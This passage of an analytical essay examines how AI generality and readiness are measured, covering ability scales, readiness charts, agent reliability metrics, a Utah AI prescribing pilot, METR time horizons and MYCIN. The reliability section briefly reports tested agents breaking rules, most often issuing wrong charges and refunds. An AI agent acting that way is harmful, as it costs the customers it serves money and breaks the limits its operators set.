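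Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for natural science knowledge and an average accuracy of 62% on the 3,785 questions involved. The authors point out that copying the hardest questions many times over would push this average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. An ability on a fixed scale therefore depends less on the choice of test questions than an average score does.

The scales also help in analyzing tasks that bundle several smaller ones. An exercise that contains ten easy additions, and is marked correct only if all ten answers are right, is harder than a single addition but needs no more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues assign the extra difficulty to the scale for length. A similar analysis could show whether a broad level of generality requires a new ability or only a larger number of familiar ones.

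Many benchmarks measure something other than their labels suggest. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on most of the other scales. The name of a generality level could mislead in the same way.

Good levels should also help us predict results on tasks that weren't used to draw them. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to use the demand ratings to predict whether a language model would answer a given question correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. The figures below give the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They are averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

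| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks but held up better on unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that the levels capture something real about difficulty. The authors also intended the levels to be evenly spaced, but this result is not evidence of that, because their predictor was a random forest, which splits data at thresholds and so depends almost entirely on the order of the levels.

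Some curves were steeper than others. On the attention scale, most models went from usually succeeding to usually failing around levels 3 and 4, while on social science knowledge, success declined more gradually. Performance can therefore fall quickly even on a scale that wasn't designed around one particular technology, so we can't dismiss every step as an artefact. But each curve is a smooth S-shape fitted to at most six levels, so a sudden drop between two levels would look like a steep slope.

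People still made many of the choices. The researchers chose the list of abilities over several rounds of discussion and describe it as open to extension. The five people who checked GPT-4o's ratings were all co-authors. Agreement was high, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, but outsiders might have read the descriptions differently. The main advantage over the readiness charts is that the same scales apply to every task, so nobody can adjust the levels to suit one industry's products.

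Later work has revised the scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces the rule of thumb with an estimate of *p*, the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly. The level is then

L = −log_B(*p*),

where B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. The estimate itself comes from a language model, which adjusts for demographic differences.

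*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the approach to jobs but notes that its profiles describe a language model on its own. Companies increasingly give models memory, planning software and other tools that make up for their weaknesses, which limits what the profiles show about readiness. The paper's method also lets strength in one ability partly offset weakness in another. If this is common, a system may reach a broad level without meeting every demand separately.

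The 18 scales do not put generality on a single line. One task can be harder than another on logic but easier on social understanding, so neither task's demands include all of the other's. Zhou and colleagues keep the scales separate, which avoids an arbitrary ordering but gives no simple curve to compare with TRLs.

Their test had too few difficult questions for the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the set correctly, and the best models still had some success at level 5. The researchers proposed a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10. The scales cover only text and leave out robotics and most of navigation, so they can't yet show whether the levels for home robots are too far apart.

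## The view that reliability, cost and rules hold deployment back

A broad version of a technology may already work but go unused because it fails too often, costs more than it saves or lacks legal approval. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used safety, usability and public expectations to explain curves that stay flat at a middling technology readiness level (TRL).

Such obstacles can also produce a step, because they usually hold back the broad version of a system more than the narrow one. A broader system will encounter more situations that nobody tested, so its maker has to do more to satisfy customers and regulators.

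### How rules and costs affect the ratings

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues meant to leave out regulation, even though TRL 8 requires certification. They also meant to leave out the cost of deployment, but their introduction lists affordable deployment as one of three conditions for AI to be ready and counts human oversight as a cost.

Rules are a poor explanation for the general home cleaner's TRL of 1, because the lowest TRLs are defined by early research, and nobody needs a certificate to try out an idea in a laboratory. Rules are a more plausible explanation for the two levels just below full driving automation, which were rated at TRL 5 to 7.

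Rules also vary from place to place. Some places have banned face recognition while China has it in operation, so the same technology can get different ratings depending on where the assessor looks. Write Rⱼ(G) for the highest TRL that any team has reached in place *j*. The charts plot the best team anywhere, which means that

R(G) = maxⱼ Rⱼ(G).

A ban in one city doesn't lower R(G) as long as some team can operate elsewhere. Rules can therefore produce a step on the chart only if they apply nearly everywhere a capable team might work. Someone who wants to know when a product will reach their own city needs Rⱼ instead, which local rules can greatly lower.

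### From invention to widespread use

The best-known case for slow deployment comes from Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. Narayanan divides the process into three stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their 2025 essay of the same name.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
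|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: researchers develop methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
| Innovation: companies turn these into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, the last stretch of product development, and slow adoption |
| Diffusion: people adopt the products and adapt to them | Individuals who create simple apps with AI | Surveys and economic indicators | Learning, safety, organisational change, laws and norms |

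A system can reach TRL 9 with very few users, so most of the diffusion stage lies beyond the readiness scale. Slow diffusion therefore can't by itself explain a low rating. Narayanan argues, however, that slow diffusion also slows innovation, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which it can do only where people use it. The example in the talk is self-driving cars, which took decades.

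The essay also describes a "ladder of generality", in which each rung is a way of getting computers to do new tasks with less human effort. Machine learning was one rung, because programmers could collect examples instead of writing rules for each task. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes progress up the ladder as slow, messy and tied to human institutions, and therefore not something that buying more chips can speed up.

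This ladder ranks methods by the effort they save, while the generality levels on the Commission's charts rank systems by what they can handle. A method can therefore move up the ladder without moving any product to a broader level. For instance, a language model makes it easy to build a program that answers legal questions, but lawyers may not be able to trust the answers. Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but that a lawyer's job involves more than answering bar exam questions.

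Organisations may also have to change before a technology is much use to them. Narayanan compares AI to electricity in factories, which brought benefits only after owners had reorganised the work around it.

Radiology is harder to interpret. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be any known ability in which radiologists beat AI. If that's right, something other than capability is protecting their jobs. But radiology may require abilities that nobody has thought to test, in which case a poorly designed scale would be part of the explanation.

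### The gap between capability and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably. How much this gap matters depends on how serious the system's mistakes would be and whether anyone checks its work.

Suppose that checking a result costs *r* and catches every mistake, and that an uncaught mistake costs *L*. If a share *q* of the results are wrong, dropping the check saves money only when

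*q* < *r* / *L*.

If a check costs $10 and a mistake costs $1,000, the system can run unchecked once it fails less than 1% of the time. If a mistake costs $1 million, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 100,000. The same system could therefore be ready for one job and far from ready for another, even if both jobs require the same ability.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same distinction between helping a person and replacing one. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions. One that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be a useful assistant, yet it would be unacceptable working alone. They think human review allowed coding assistants to spread despite their mistakes.

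The paper, which Narayanan also co-wrote, measures reliability with twelve metrics in four groups. The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline.

| Property | How they tested it | What they found |
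|---|---|---|
| Consistency | They ran each task five times | Low for all models, which chose similar kinds of action but in varying order |
| Robustness | They caused tool failures, changed data formats and reworded the instructions | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but rewording still threw many of them off |
| Predictability | They asked each agent how confident it was after a task | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
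| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and judged the harm | The newest models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem |

The measure of consistency shows why average accuracy isn't enough. If *pₜ* is the share of runs in which an agent solves task *t*, its outcome consistency over *T* tasks is

C = (1/T) Σ (2*pₜ* − 1)².

Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate. One always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 20, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other solves every task four times out of five and scores only 0.36. A company could give the first agent just the 80 tasks it can do, but couldn't rely on the second for any task.

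Consistency partly depends on accuracy, although the authors describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with average accuracy *a* must have a consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and about 0.96 at 99%. A model that became accurate enough would therefore also become consistent, though it could remain inconsistent for a long time before then.

Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

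The overall score leaves out safety, which the researchers calculate by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from one. An agent that did the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99, and averaging that with other scores would hide the danger further. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise warns that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. For agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory, it adds two properties, whether they can recover from failures and whether people can govern them.

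These results support the view that a capable system may not be usable, but the reason is less clear. If years of rapid progress in capability have barely improved consistency, reliability may need a new method, in which case the obstacle would be a research gap after all. But calibration (how well confidence matches success) and safety improved noticeably, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that developers had worked on them. Consistency might also improve if developers worked on it.

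The test was also fairly small. It included only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each benchmark used a single set of supporting software. Stronger models have come out since.

### Whether AI could spread faster than earlier technologies

The speed at which people took up chatbots seems to contradict a forecast of decades. Narayanan replies that many people use AI but not for much of their work. About 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which the talk translates into a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. (The two ranges imply that AI made each of those hours about 25% more productive.)

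This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the number of users as a measure of economic impact. But we would also expect a low share of hours early in a fast transition. To tell a fast transition from a slow one, we would need to know how quickly the share was growing, not just its level at one date. The figures also come from the early years of generative AI, before agents could take on long tasks.

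A second objection is that general models need little adaptation. If one model can translate, write code and answer customers, companies don't have to develop a separate system for each job, and the innovation stage should get shorter. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has happened in translation and board games, but argue that it hasn't in high-stakes uses that are hard to simulate, where developers can't let a system learn from millions of mistakes.

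AI might also speed up its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a company's records, or by training the staff who will use it. Narayanan answers that adoption happens at human speed, and that greater intelligence helps less than people expect. More computing power makes a chess program better, but medical research also depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. "Most tasks aren't like chess," Narayanan concludes in the talk. This reply is convincing where the delay comes from a clinical trial or a change in the law, but much weaker in programming, where software can test the results within minutes and the customers already work on computers.

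*ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make AI a normal technology. If that is right, the pace of these effects so far is a poor guide to their pace in later decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't base their argument on the pace of model releases. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call it strange that some readers became more sympathetic to their view because they were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. They also accept that the view can seem almost tautological to those who hold it. The view is hard to test in general because it is compatible with both good and bad model releases, so individual products may be more informative.

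### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York company, writes initial prescriptions for acne. The price starts at $4.99 a month. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

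The task is deliberately narrow. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system offers only treatments applied to the skin, doesn't cover severe acne, and must choose from preapproved treatment pathways.

Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description of the stages:

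| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must give written approval.

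Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If so, the system had met the target for agreement before the pilot began, and it needed permission and evidence of safety more than a better method. Agreement is an imperfect measure, though, because two physicians may reasonably choose different creams, and a physician and an AI system can make the same mistake.

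Meeting the safety target would also rule out only fairly common harms. If a serious reaction affects a share *q* of patients, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% with 100 patients when *q* is 3%, and with 500 patients when *q* is 0.6%. Ruling out common harms may be enough for mild acne, which the company calls well understood and low risk, but not for drugs with rare and dangerous side effects.

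On the readiness scale, this looks like TRL 7, for which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give testing in a real clinical setting as an example. Patients are using the system, but the state has not certified it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla twelve months of limited relief from state rules but does not endorse or approve its technology. Nolla may not disclaim liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. The state also can't waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

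An earlier Utah pilot shows how long the first stage can last. Doctronic's AI helps to renew existing prescriptions, and Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported in November that a practitioner still authorised every request. In April, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the programme, arguing that renewals require a fresh clinical assessment. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Part of the difficulty is that nobody has settled how good such systems must be. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, said it is not known whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis.

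Utah is now considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law of November 24 that would confine AI systems to temporary agreements like Nolla's if they prescribe without "meaningful review". Checking only a sample, or checking after the patient has the result, wouldn't count. Nolla's second and third stages rely on such checks. If the draft became law unchanged, Nolla's system couldn't become an ordinary product in Utah without a physician approving each prescription, even if the system made no mistakes. Those approvals would bring back much of the cost that the AI was meant to save.

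Liability could discourage hospitals from using AI even as an assistant. Nonalgorithmic reports an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but the figure fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms.

Rules and costs explain why AI prescribing of acne creams remains a pilot better than they explain why no AI system does everything a family doctor does. Nolla made its system dependable partly by limiting it to a short list of treatments and excluding severe cases. A system without those limits might fail too often, even if regulators allowed it.

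## How smooth improvement can produce sudden usefulness

An AI system's usefulness can jump even when its reliability improves steadily. A system that fails too often to sell this year may fail less often next year, but a product often has to reach some minimum reliability before anyone can use it. Years of steady improvement can therefore go unnoticed until the system passes that minimum and seems to become useful all at once.

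### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate of progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where one advance in 2007 equaled a little over five years of progress.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search for such jumps in 37 or 38 trends (the post gives both numbers). Ten events clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more added between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best extrapolation, but the earlier trends were too unclear to make this remarkable. The causes given for the ten largest jumps vary, and some are guesses.

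| Event | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The crossing became about four times faster than by the fastest liner | Planes had been getting faster for years but lacked the range |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes | A missile has to fly very fast to get that far at all |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives went from about twice as powerful as TNT to about 4,500 times | A new source of energy, huge spending, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material |
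| The Paris Gun, First World War | Shells reached 25 miles up, against a known record of about 1 mile | Possibly demand, since Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | The highest working temperature rose from around 30 to over 90 kelvin | Scientists had found an unexpected class of materials |

AI Impacts (2015) estimates that the first nonstop transatlantic flight increased the speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic by as much as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. It puts the increase from the first intercontinental ballistic missile at about 500 years of progress.

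Large jumps made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend. That is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers had picked trends in which people suspected jumps. Four of the ten events also came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. Features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps of any size per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures.

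Fifteen trends had a sharp, lasting change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace regards this as a quick observation that needs checking. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jump.

### Whether AI is a special case

AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump near artificial general intelligence convincing, though it considers the question open.

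Humans separated from other apes recently in evolutionary terms but have achieved far more, so one argument is that a small improvement in an AI system might also make a huge difference. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are now good at, such as science, so engineers who aim directly at those abilities might find useful intermediate versions that evolution skipped. Human success may also owe more to language and shared inventions than to individual intelligence.

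Another argument is that general intelligence may depend on a single simple idea. Finding that idea would close a research gap and produce a jump. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps are rare.

A third possibility is that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Each round might be only a little faster than the last, so progress would not strictly jump, though it could look that way from outside. AI Impacts objected that such feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else.

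There is now some direct evidence of this loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubled rate is good evidence that the loop is not negligible, though it shows faster progress rather than a sudden jump.

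A fourth argument is that a system's skills are uneven. To replace a person, it has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by the time its weakest skill is good enough, its others may be far better than a human's. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to be allowed everywhere, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could improve abruptly. AI Impacts objects that a new technology can usually take over part of a job first. How abrupt the change is therefore depends on whether the job can be divided.

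### How a threshold turns gradual progress into a jump

Transatlantic flight shows the mechanism most clearly. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But a plane could not set a crossing record until it could fly about 1,600 miles. By the time one could, planes were much faster than ships, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared as a sudden jump in the record for crossing speed.

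A sudden jump in usefulness can be predictable. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets get faster could have forecast a jump in how fast weapons could be delivered, because the speed a rocket needs to cross an ocean follows from physics.

Long tasks have a threshold of their own. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each fails with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance of completing the task is

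P = (1 − *e*)ⁿ,

which is close to exp(−*ne*) when *e* is small.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above. For someone who needs the 100-step task, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% turns a system that almost never works into one that works about a third of the time, and the next improvement may turn it into a product. Someone with a 1,000-step task would hardly notice the first improvement.

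The change is less sudden than it looks in the table. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 22, or four and a half halvings, however long the task is. If developers halve the error rate every four months, the rise takes about a year and a half. If each halving takes two years, the rise takes about nine years.

The formula assumes errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks, which raises the share of tasks a system completes at a given average accuracy. Suppose a system makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it completes about 57% of the tasks instead of the 37% the formula gives.

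The formula also assumes that one mistake ruins the task. If the system gets 99% of steps right but notices 90% of its mistakes and repeats those steps, the uncorrected error rate falls to about 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Better checking can therefore raise the success rate as much as making a tenth as many mistakes in the first place.

When a finished result is easy to check, the system can also repeat the whole task. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, five independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. This helps a program that writes mathematical proofs, since a checker can reject the failures. Repeating the task doesn't help when a failure can't be undone, such as when a robot drops and breaks a plate.

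### The dispute over emergent abilities

Similar arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. One example was adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) could hardly do this, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion.

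Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sharpness came largely from the scoring. A model usually gets credit for a sum only if every digit is right. If it gets each of *L* digits right with probability *p*, its score is roughly *p* to the power *L*. As *p* rises smoothly, this score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

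The main experiment in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When the same outputs were scored by how many symbols had to be changed to correct them, the improvement was gradual. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

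Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain sudden gains. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and compared their test results with how well they predicted text. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

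The dispute was about whether abilities are predictable. For a user, the strict score may still be the right one, because a bank balance with one of its four digits wrong is useless. Usefulness can therefore still arrive suddenly, though Schaeffer and colleagues' result makes it easier to foresee.

### Time horizons

METR tracks a quantity that is meant to grow smoothly even when individual abilities do not. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, and not how long the model can run. If *h* is the 50% horizon, METR's curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* has the form

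P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

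*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that growth sped up, with doubling times falling from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It also notes that developers greatly scaled up training during 2025 without producing a very large jump.

A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, came closer to a jump. Anthropic released it two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. At a doubling time of seven months, that increase would take about nine months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year but by March thought this much too low. However, the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been negligible or very large.

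Even a large gain would have looked small by AI Impacts' measure. If the horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply it by about 145,000, turning five hours into more than three centuries of full-time work. The absence of a ten-year jump is therefore weak evidence that AI won't surprise people, because even a few months' lead can be disruptive in a field that moves this fast.

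The trend's doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

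Equal multiples of human time may not be equally difficult for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small improvement could quickly carry a model through the 2-to-30-minute range, and its time horizon would seem to jump. This resembles a level artefact, except that the scale produces a jump over time instead of a step between levels.

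METR also cautions that most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they have clear instructions and success criteria. The people whose completion times serve as the human baseline knew no more about the project than a new employee would. It reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

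METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different levels. Its 2025 comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, reported that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. Driving was the exception, with the horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance software doubling only about once every 20 months.

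### From a trend to a product

A 50% horizon would be a strange standard for most products. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. The model had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

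We can still estimate how short it would be. One simple way is to assume that the system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, which is equivalent to the calculation for independent steps. The other is to extend METR's curve through the two published figures.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon with a constant failure rate | GPT-5's horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
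| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | About 30 seconds |

The published 80% figure is well below what a constant failure rate would give, probably because some tasks are much harder for the model than others of the same length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

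On these estimates, the 99% horizon is between 70 and 280 times shorter than the 50% one, a gap of six to eight doublings. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend. If so, a system that completes half of the tasks of a given length would reach 99% about 2 to 2.7 years later with a doubling time of four months, or 10 to 14 years later at the rate for Tesla's software. These are rough extrapolations, but they show that similar-looking trends can lead to very different waits for a product.

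Work inside companies also differs from METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared models' horizons at 80% success on real work at OpenAI and Google with predictions extrapolated from METR's data for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. They rely on a conversion from a separate index of AI capabilities, which adds error, and Naam had little data from Anthropic. But the conversion alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides similar evidence. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two at the top of its capabilities index.

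Such work may be hardest to automate where nobody can quickly check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, both in training and in use. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Time horizons measured on software tasks are therefore a poor guide to when AI will be ready for work that depends on judgement.

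Even with a reliable forecast of capability, we could not predict when a product will arrive without knowing the threshold it must meet, which depends on how much harm mistakes do and how much work it takes to check for them. Where customers' thresholds differ widely, smooth progress should lead to smooth adoption. Programmers, for example, can hand over short tasks first and longer ones later, and can review whatever they don't trust. A sudden change is more likely where everyone faces the same threshold. A car company that wants to remove the driver, for instance, needs a system that can manage the whole journey alone.

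## Expert systems and the gap to broad knowledge

Of the nine charts that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called flatter or steep, the one for expert systems has the largest drop, with the top rating falling from TRL 9 at one level of generality to TRL 1 at the next. Companies were using programs that reasoned about a single specialism, but nobody had demonstrated a program with real common sense, even in a laboratory. Language models have since closed most of that gap.

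### How a rule-based system reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter from the team's book about the project, describes MYCIN's two main parts. The knowledge base holds what infection specialists know, mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine applies those rules to a particular patient.

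The rules form a chain when the conclusion of one is a condition of another, without anyone linking them in advance. In the chain below, the first rule is slightly shortened from one in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* (1976), and the other two are only illustrations.

| Rule | If | Then | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and aerobic | It belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae | 0.8 |
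| 2 | It belongs to that family, and the infection began in the urinary tract | It is *E. coli* | 0.7 |
| 3 | It is *E. coli* | Consider drug D | 1 |

MYCIN works mainly backwards from its goal. To choose a drug with rule 3, it needs the organism's identity, so it tries rule 2. Rule 2 requires the organism's family, so it tries rule 1. Rule 1 requires laboratory results, so the program asks the doctor for them.

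The certainty factors run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). To get the certainty of a conclusion, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by that of its least certain condition. Suppose the laboratory is sure of everything except the rod shape, which it puts at 0.9. The family then gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and *E. coli* gets 0.7 × 0.72, or about 0.5. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is

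*x* + *y*(1 − *x*),

so a further rule worth 0.4 would raise *E. coli* to about 0.7. These numbers are not probabilities. They record how strongly the specialists thought one fact supported another. The doctor can also ask for the reasons behind a recommendation and see the rules that led to it.

### What MYCIN and XCON achieved

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student prescribed drugs from the same written summaries that MYCIN used. The researchers added the treatment that each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing that a program had written some of them.

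| Prescriber | Share of ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases in which most raters accepted the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 |
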